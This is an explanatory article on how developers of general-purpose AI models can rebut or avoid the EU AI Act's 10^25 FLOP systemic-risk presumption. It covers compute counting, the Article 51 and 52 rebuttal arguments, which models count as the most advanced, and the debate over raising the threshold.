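# How developers can contest a systemic-risk classification under the EU AI Act, and how other regimes handle rebuttal

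## How the AI Act decides which models pose systemic risk

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Every provider of such a model, meaning whoever develops it (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market, has documentation and copyright duties. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" have additional, heavier duties. The European Commission enforces both sets of duties through its AI Office.

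The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced models if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. The developer then has heavier duties, but it can try to convince the Commission that its model is an exception.

### Counting training compute

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and take about a thousand years to reach 10^25.

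For a language model, two figures give a good estimate of the total. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learns. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain the arithmetic. Running a token through the model (the forward pass) costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards (the backward pass) costs about twice as much, so four more. That makes six operations for every parameter and every token:

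training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding document on how the Commission interprets the Act and intends to enforce it, contains the same formula. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active parameters count.

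Take a hypothetical developer with a dense model of 120 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (120 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 8% over the line. Had the developer stopped at 13.8 trillion tokens, the same model would have stayed just under it.

The developer can check this figure against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips actually reach. Erben and colleagues put that share at 20% to 60% for language models. At 40%, 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, would need about 79 days to train the 120-billion-parameter model.

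Neither method is exact. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found a gap of about 6% between the simple formula (3.8 × 10^25) and a detailed calculation (4.06 × 10^25). The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. That margin hardly matters for a model far above the threshold, but it does for the 120-billion-parameter model, because 30% either side of its estimate runs from about 0.76 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^25, which includes the threshold of 10^25.

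Under Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, the total includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as the main training run ("pre-training"), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The European Commission adds that providers must count the computation used to generate synthetic data that the public cannot access, including discarded samples, but may leave out safety testing and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler had argued for counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%. That was a fair point in 2024 but is much weaker now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training. If the 15 trillion tokens in the example cover only pre-training, the total is higher than 1.08 × 10^25.

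### From compute to legal status

Article 51 of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Under Article 51(1)(a), the model has "high-impact capabilities", as shown by suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

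Article 51(1)(a) would be hard to apply by itself because the Act does not specify which tools to use to evaluate a model or what scores it must reach. Article 51(2) therefore presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust this threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and whether 10^25 is already out of date is disputed.

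Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the recorded capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this standard is relative, a model that meets it now can later fall short as other models advance, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

The definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), has several parts:

- The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.
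- It must have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, through the many products and services that other companies build on the model.

On this wording nobody needs to have suffered harm yet. Foreseeable harm is enough, and so, for the market-impact part, is reach.

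The 120-billion-parameter model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities under Article 51(2). Such capabilities satisfy Article 51(1)(a), so the model has systemic-risk status before any official has examined it or heard of it. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

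Classification here means acquiring this status automatically, and designation means a decision by the Commission about a particular model, although Article 51 uses the word "classified" for both. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, does not trigger the presumption, but the Commission could still designate it. After classification, the Commission treats the heavier duties as applying from the moment the model met the condition. After a designation under Annex XIII, they apply from the moment the provider learns of the decision. A developer can't delay the duties by failing to notify the Commission, because Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model that it should have been told about and was not, and the duties then apply from the day the model qualified.

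### What a presumption does

A presumption lets a decision-maker treat one fact as proved once someone has shown another. Many legal systems presume that a person who has been missing for long enough is dead, so a court needs only evidence of the absence, not a body. If the presumption is rebuttable, proof that the person is alive defeats it.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption, so a developer can concede the operation count and still argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. If the threshold were a fixed rule, the developer could dispute only the count. A speed limit is a fixed rule of this kind. A driver who exceeded it can dispute the measured speed, but she cannot escape the fine by proving that she drove safely, because safety is the reason for the limit and not a condition of the offence.

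The presumption spares the Commission from having to show that each model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission needs only the compute figure, which the provider itself must report. In the Commission's view, the provider then bears the burden of producing contrary evidence. If nobody produces any, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The provider presents its arguments under Article 52(2), together with its notification.

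### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers used training compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are much harder to measure. The scientific basis is scaling laws, which describe how language models predict text more accurately as developers increase training compute. The models also tend to improve at other tasks.

Timing was probably the best practical argument for a compute threshold. Developers can't get a benchmark score until they have a model to test, but they reserve chips and budget for large models in advance. According to Recital 112, this planning lets providers know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. The developer in the example could have done the multiplication above before buying any chip time.

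Outsiders can also check the compute figure. Heim and Koessler point out that a company that rents out computing power can see how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. They add that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making it much less capable, but training the same design with less compute generally produces a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in computing alone, which was too expensive for most universities and small firms.

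The same authors call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because it correlates imperfectly with prediction error, as does prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Erben and colleagues find that compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any one of them. In an experiment they cite, fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised a small model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% on a standard test of school mathematics, for about 2% more compute, an increase that would barely show in a FLOP count.

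Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They compare it to the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks. A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that used little compute, so the AI Act allows such a model to be designated as posing systemic risk. The threshold can also capture a model that used a lot of compute but turned out unremarkable, or that lacks the risk the law is aimed at for some other reason. In that case, the developer can rebut the classification.

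### What depends on the status

Systemic-risk status brings four extra duties under Article 55, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises:

- **Evaluation:** the provider tests the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- **Risk mitigation:** the provider assesses possible systemic risks at EU level, traces their sources and reduces them.
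- **Incident reporting:** the provider tracks serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay.
- **Cybersecurity:** the provider protects both the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Developers who publish their models openly also lose three exemptions if the model is classified as posing systemic risk. Under Article 53, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and the relevant technical information public, does not normally have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or an information package for companies that build on the model. If the provider is based outside the EU, it also does not need an authorised representative there. If the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model planned to release it openly, it would lose all three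 exemptions by exceeding the threshold by 8%.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore EUR 15 million for a company with a turnover below EUR 500 million, and EUR 300 million for one with a turnover of EUR 10 billion. The same formula applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, but systemic-risk status raises the exposure because it adds duties that a provider can breach.

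The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to designate models and accept or reject rebuttals since the same day. Its powers to enforce the duties, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July marks no change to Article 51 or Article 52.

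## Four claims a developer can make

A developer can give four different reasons why its model should not have systemic-risk status:

- Generality: the model is not a general-purpose model.
- Compute: the developer used no more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.
- Capability: the developer used more than that, but the model still falls short of the most advanced ones.
- Risk: the model is as capable as the most advanced ones, but it does not pose a systemic risk.

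Only the arguments about capability and risk are rebuttals under Article 52(2), because a provider submits a rebuttal with its notification, and a developer whose model is not general-purpose or stayed under the threshold has nothing to notify. Such a developer decides for itself that the rules do not apply. If it is wrong, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer for not notifying.

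Such a developer still needs to have its reasons ready. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from these requests that the office expects providers to have already checked the criteria for general-purpose models and for systemic risk.

### The model is not general-purpose

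The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not specify how to measure either. The European Commission therefore uses a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets it because the model's output is text, but the Commission does not consider the model general-purpose if it can do nothing else competently. The same goes for a model that can only increase the resolution of images. A chess model doesn't meet the rule of thumb, since it generates neither language nor pictures. But a model that fails the rule of thumb is still general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

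The developer therefore has to show that the model can do only a few things well. Selling it for only one purpose is not enough, because the definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The European Commission adds in its FAQ that a model tuned for one task can still be general-purpose, as can a model that works with only one medium, such as video, if that medium is flexible enough. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects litigation over which models count as general-purpose.

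A developer that shows its model is not general-purpose gains more than it could from any of the other claims. The model escapes both the basic duties for general-purpose models and the extra ones for systemic risk. The Commission also cannot designate it later, however risky it is, because Article 51 covers only general-purpose models. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including design and weaponisation. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But ESM3 does not generate human language, and the Commission's examples of models outside the rules include those that model "physical systems". Qureshi and colleagues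 conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way.

Recital 98 provides a counterargument, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, as general. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues put this model's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but that figure is probably for the largest, 98-billion-parameter version. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest model.

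### The training compute is below the threshold

The Guidelines let developers leave some compute out of the count. For a model close to 10^25 FLOP, some of these exclusions are large enough to decide whether it crosses the threshold.

A developer can claim that its compute total includes repeated calculations that don't count. To save memory during training, a developer can discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The European Commission lets developers leave out the extra two, so a developer whose chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations this way would report 0.9 × 10^25, which is under the threshold. This doesn't lower the estimate of 1.08 × 10^25 for the 120-billion-parameter model, because that estimate already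 used the formula with six operations.

A more generous exclusion applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer must count the computation the stronger model used to write non-public training data, but not the computation used to train that model. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 2 trillion tokens of text. At two operations per parameter and token, that takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, including those 2 trillion, takes another 2.2 × 10^24. The total is 3.8 × 10^24, well under the threshold, even if the stronger model took 10^26 to train. The smaller model may be much more capable than one would expect from its compute.

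Other rules raise the count. A developer that merges two separately trained models, each made with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, must add the two figures, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Operations on low-precision numbers also count in full, even though they use fewer computing resources.

A model that is under the compute threshold at release may cross it later. The Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, and tells providers to keep monitoring their compute throughout. If a developer releases a model trained with 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP and later uses another 10% of that amount to improve it, the total passes 10^25 and the developer must notify. The developer could reply that Recital 111 mentions only methods used "prior to deployment". That is a reasonable reading of the wording, but it would let a developer release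 a model early and do much of the training afterwards without counting it.

Even a correct count below the threshold does not rule out designation.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model faces an additional threshold. The European Commission considers it the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. (The Guidelines refer to this rule as paragraph 60, but it appears as paragraph 63 in the July 2025 print.)

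The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. A third of the original training compute is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the 120-billion-parameter model and about 1.27 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 to modify the Llama model, more than the threshold for a new model, without becoming a provider under the rule of thumb. It might still count as a provider under the underlying test, since that much training could well change the model's capabilities significantly.

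If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took, it uses a fixed figure instead. The figure is a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic-risk status, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

If the original model has systemic-risk status, the Commission presumes that a modified model that crosses the line has high-impact capabilities too, and the company must notify it. If the original does not have that status, the company must add the compute used for the modification to the compute used for the original. For example, a company that uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 8 × 10^24 has used more than a third of the original amount, and the combined 1.2 × 10^25 triggers the ordinary presumption. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were yet large enough for these rules to apply.

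### The model is not among the most advanced

From here on, the developer accepts that its model is general-purpose and that its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, but argues that the compute figure is a misleading measure of what the model can do.

A developer can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones and therefore lacks high-impact capabilities. Systemic risks are by definition specific to those capabilities, so the model cannot pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense, however much harm it might do, and the developer does not have to discuss harm. The European Commission accepts this reasoning and asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design and training, including how they selected their data. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds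 the threshold, which helps a developer whose model is only 8% over.

Article 52(2) is open to a provider whose model "meets the condition" in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. Read literally, this would prevent a developer from using the procedure to argue that its model lacks those capabilities, although the presumption seems to allow that argument. The Commission avoids this result by letting any provider that had to notify because of the presumption argue that the presumption is wrong for its model. Recital 112 supports that approach, because it describes the notification as following from "requirements that lead to the presumption". It is also hard to see how the presumption could otherwise be rebutted.

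Developers will probably rely on this argument more often as training runs grow, because more of the models that pass the 10^25 threshold will be well behind the leaders. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it.

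### The model is capable but poses no systemic risk

If a model is among the most advanced, its developer can't argue that its capabilities fall short of that level. The developer can only try to show that the model poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The Act does not define that phrase, and whether this argument can ever succeed depends on how Articles 51 and 52 interact.

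On one reading, high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. Article 51(1) classifies a model if it meets "any" of two conditions, one of which is having these capabilities. Recital 111 states more directly that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that introduces the longer document, describes the most advanced models as "those that pose systemic risks". If this reading holds without exception, the developer of a leading model cannot rebut the classification, and Article 52(2) helps only developers whose models turned out weaker than their compute suggested.

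Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a systemic-risk classification. Otherwise, they point out, a leading model would be classified this way even if something such as "near-perfect guardrails" meant it posed no systemic risk. They rely on the separate definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). On their reading, a developer could concede that its model is one of the best in the world and still rebut the classification by disproving any one element of that definition, such as that the risk can spread at scale.

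Article 52 best fits a position between the two. It lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", words that would be nearly pointless if high-impact capabilities always meant systemic risk. But under Article 52(3), the Commission rejects the arguments if the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove each element of Article 3(65). High-impact capabilities are enough unless the provider shows that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission seems to take this view in its Guidelines, where it accepts that such models "typically" pose systemic risks and that there may be exceptions. It gives an example of an argument that fails, but no example of one that would succeed.

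Much also depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three meanings:

- The type of risk exists only in the most advanced models. Few risks would pass this test, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Almost any developer could then escape.
- The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models. A developer could escape by showing that its model adds little to the danger from weaker ones.
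- The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have but do not have to themselves, such as writing text. Developers would then find it very hard to escape, because even false statements and discrimination could count.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader definition, but conclude that the one about the level of risk prevails. It matches the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and Recital 110, according to which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. Under this definition, the developer can test how much more its model helps an attacker than an older model does.

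### Why safeguards do not count

The European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a ground for exclusion, even if the model refuses dangerous requests and the developer monitors its users. In the Commission's view, the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. The provider can use the same safeguards to fulfil its duties under Article 55.

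This rule makes sense because if safeguards removed the status, they would also remove the duty to test them, repair them and report serious incidents when they fail. Even if the developer wants to keep the safeguards, a user may find a way round them, or someone with a copy of the model may train them away. Recital 110 lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk.

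A developer could object that the line between a safeguard and a characteristic of the model is artificial. If a model never learned how to make a nerve agent, that is a fact about the model, even if the developer arranged it for safety reasons. Who can use the model may also be one of its characteristics. Recital 110 lists "release and distribution strategies" alongside autonomy and access to tools, and Recital 111 allows thresholds to reflect how a developer places a model on the market and how many users it may affect. Since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions reach, it would be odd if limited reach could never help show that a model is safe.

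The best reply treats removed capabilities and access limits differently. If a capability is missing and others cannot easily restore it, the developer's claim is about what the model can do. The Commission's list of useful information includes "data curation and processing techniques", so it can hardly refuse to consider the effects of data filtering. But Article 52(2) requires the absence of risk to come from the characteristics of the model, and an access limit is a company decision that can be reversed the next day, leaving the model as dangerous as before.

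A low number of users does not take a model outside the definition of systemic risk either. Under Article 3(65), foreseeable harm is enough even without wide reach, and the risk only has to be one that "can" spread at scale.

This reply goes further than the Commission's text, which does not distinguish between a refusal the developer trained into the model and knowledge the model never had. The Guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could draw the line elsewhere. Under Hacker and colleagues' reading, even very good guardrails might count.

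### Four hard cases

The developer of a video generator trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would struggle to show that it is not general-purpose, because the European Commission's rule of thumb includes turning text into video and a flexible generator can produce very varied material. The developer has a better chance of showing that the model is less capable than the best general-purpose models. The Commission writes that no other medium gives a model as wide a range of abilities as language does, so a model that can make films but cannot write code or reason in text may fall well short of them. If the Commission instead compares the model with other video generators, the developer would have to argue about risk, and the model's ability to produce realistic fake footage would be an obvious problem.

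A rebuttal is easiest when a model used its compute inefficiently, but the developer should first check where the waste occurred. Suppose the developer's chips performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations, of which 0.4 × 10^25 went into a failed training run that was abandoned. The Guidelines do not mention abandoned runs, but they let developers leave out failed experiments, and nothing from this run contributed to the final model. The count would then be 0.9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, so the developer would have nothing to rebut. If the waste was instead in the successful run, say because of poor data or an outdated design, all of that compute counts, and the developer has to show that the model is weaker than its compute suggests.

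The developer of a leading model that only a few hospitals can use has a much weaker case. The model is general-purpose whatever the hospitals do with it. It is also on the market, because the Commission counts copying a model onto a single customer's own computers as placing it on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover even models that companies never release publicly. The developer can still argue that having few users makes the model less risky. Hacker and colleagues' reading gives this argument some support, because a model inside a few hospitals is not part of many other products. But the argument would probably fail, because the developer could sign up a thousand more customers without changing the model, and the contracts would not restrain someone who stole a copy.

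Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data is more promising, because it changes the model itself. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP but first removes all detailed material on dangerous pathogens and toxins from the data. If the model still matches the leaders at most other things, the developer will probably have to argue about its risks, and filtering addresses only some of them. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models specifies four systemic risks, which Hacker and colleagues list as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A model trained without material on pathogens may still be very good at breaking into computers. It may also be able to find the missing material through web search, and if the developer publishes the model, others can train it on that material.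 A developer could filter for cyberattacks as well, but much of that knowledge is ordinary programming knowledge, and removing more of it makes it easier to argue that the model is no longer one of the most advanced.

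## What counts as one of the most advanced models

The AI Act does not list the most advanced models, but a developer needs to know which they are before it can argue that its own is not one of them.

In its Guidelines, the European Commission rejects a fixed level of capability and expects the required level to change as capabilities increase and as "risks evolve". The required level could therefore rise even if the best models stopped improving, because a once-risky model may become less risky when society has built up defences against it, as Erben and colleagues point out.

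The Commission compares the model with others at the time of notification, which often puts the developer at a disadvantage. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main training run starts, developers know that a model will cross the threshold. They then have two weeks to notify, but training typically takes two to six months, so they have to compare a forecast for their own model with results that rivals have already achieved. By the time their model is ready, those rivals may well have released better ones.

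The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but a large excess is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not considered much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. How far a model's compute is above 10^25 FLOP also matters less than how it compares with the compute of the leading models. For example, 6 × 10^25 FLOP is six times the threshold but only about an eighth of what was used to train Grok 4.

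### Three possible comparisons

Suppose the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model, which was trained with 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, notifies the Commission in late 2026, and the model performs about as well as others with similar compute. Whether it avoids the systemic-risk classification then depends on which models count as the most advanced.

If just the single best model counts, the developer only has to show that another model is better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026, according to *Our latest work*, the institute's page of recent publications. The 120-billion-parameter model would easily avoid classification, but so could every other company's flagship model. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted that, and they wrote "models" in the plural. In the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the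 AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, the test is whether a model is "one of the most advanced models at that point in time".

That wording suggests a leading group, but nobody has settled its size. Erben and colleagues would use compute thresholds to identify the top 10 to 20 models. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" in its database if it was among the top five by training compute at release. In September 2025, the cut-off was still the top ten, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

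The 120-billion-parameter model would probably not count as one of the most advanced under any of these cut-offs. Epoch AI has also published a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025 and gives numerical estimates for 25 of them. Of these, 23 used more compute than the 120-billion-parameter model, although a few used only slightly more. An unusually efficient model can rank higher on capability than on compute. But Grok 4 used about 46 times as much compute, so the 120-billion-parameter model would have to be extraordinarily efficient to rank among the most capable models.

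The Commission could instead choose a reference model and count every model that matches or outperforms it among the most advanced. The 120-billion-parameter model would no longer be classified if the Commission chose a current leader, but it probably would be if the reference were GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice as much as the 120-billion-parameter model, but developers have since learned to achieve more with the same compute. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but when Epoch AI estimated its compute from its benchmark scores alone, it got 1.5 × 10^25, so the model performed like others with almost twice its compute.

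A reference model would make the developer's task clearer, because the developer could run the same tests on its own model and the reference. A companion to the study by Erben and colleagues proposes a method for scoring such comparisons. But the Commission would have to replace the reference regularly, since a permanent one would be the kind of fixed level it rejects. If the Commission always chose the weakest model it still regarded as a leader, the test would in effect be whether the developer's model belonged to the leading group.

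The leading-group reading fits the Act best. Under that reading, the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model has a good case, as long as the model's benchmark results are as modest as its compute.

### How many models exceed the threshold

In 2024, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP was very likely to be one of the most advanced, because few such models existed. The table shows how quickly that changed. It combines counts by Heim and Koessler and Epoch AI with projections from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

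| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1 officially reported in the EU, a handful more estimated | none known | Heim and Koessler |
| Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 uncertain cases | 2, counting only numerical estimates | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 (projection) | no figure | about 30 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 (projection) | 165 (range 103 to 306) | 81 (range 45 to 148) | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |

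The two models above 10^26 in mid-2025 were Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Most of the others were much closer to the threshold. The median of the 25 numerical estimates was 2.5 × 10^25, and six models were at 1.2 × 10^25 or less.

By late 2026, more than 33 models must have been trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count. Epoch AI found that about two new models a month passed that threshold in 2024. Even if that pace had not increased, the total would now be nearly 70.

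In spring 2026, Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) reported that Epoch AI's count of models had risen from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. The increase can't have come from new releases, because Epoch AI had already found more than 30 models by June 2025. The figure of 12 was probably out of date or came from a narrower list.

Epoch AI's count is a rough guide to how many models the AI Act covers. It includes models from around the world, some of which may not be on the EU market. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI sometimes infers it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the method would have put Qwen-2.5 72B on the wrong side of the threshold.

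### A moving standard and a fixed number

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold effectively uses a 2023 model as its reference, but the bar set by the definition in Article 3(64) rises as the most advanced models improve. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The threshold is now too low to single out the leading models, since it also captures many that are far behind them. But it is becoming too high to capture every model as capable as GPT-4, because better training methods let developers reach that level with less compute. Technical progress can therefore be a reason to raise the threshold or to lower it, depending on which aim it serves. Erben and colleagues ask which aim that should be. The relative standard in Article 3(64) largely supports singling out the leading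 models, and therefore raising the threshold.

It is harder to say how much the threshold should rise. If lawmakers had set it to rise fivefold each year when they agreed on the Act in December 2023, it would now be 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more than any known training run has used, so the threshold would capture no publicly known model. Either compute has grown more slowly since then or developers have not disclosed larger runs.

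Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They also discuss setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would currently mean 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold would adjust automatically to progress, but developers would find it harder to plan. Leading companies would also be tempted to disclose information strategically. For instance, a company that announced a huge training run would raise the threshold, and its own smaller models might then fall below it.

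### The dispute over raising the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators by adopting a delegated act. A delegated act amends non-essential parts of a law without the full legislative procedure, although the European Parliament or the Council can block it. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, Article 51(3) contains no formula for automatic adjustment, so the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

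Before the duties began to apply, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the European Commission for a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before 2 August 2025. It argued that 10^25 captures less capable models than lawmakers had intended. It also asked for an optional test based on capabilities, but conceded that benchmarks alone did not yet offer enough legal certainty.

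Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, supported a revision along with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52(2) already lets providers submit a rebuttal, so these experts presumably wanted a clearer or more usable procedure. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its broader simplification of EU digital law.

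In February 2026, an internal Commission document listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission moved some tasks down its list, including the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. As of April, the Commission still had not promised to change the threshold, according to Bertuzzi. No delegated act appears to have followed by early December, so the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

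### Raising the threshold or relying on rebuttals

The Commission could keep the current threshold and let developers of weaker models rebut the presumption individually. The argument for this is that the presumption only determines who has to come forward, and developers whose models should not be classified have a strong incentive to object. Raising the threshold could leave important models outside the presumption. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded, for example, GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10^25) and GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25), all on Epoch AI's list. Leading companies released all three within about a year of the list's last entries.

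A higher threshold would also go out of date. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a conservative estimate of 10 and an aggressive one of 80. About as many exceeded 10^25 in mid-2025, so on the central projection a tenfold increase would give the Commission only about a year and a half before as many models exceeded the new threshold. Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030.

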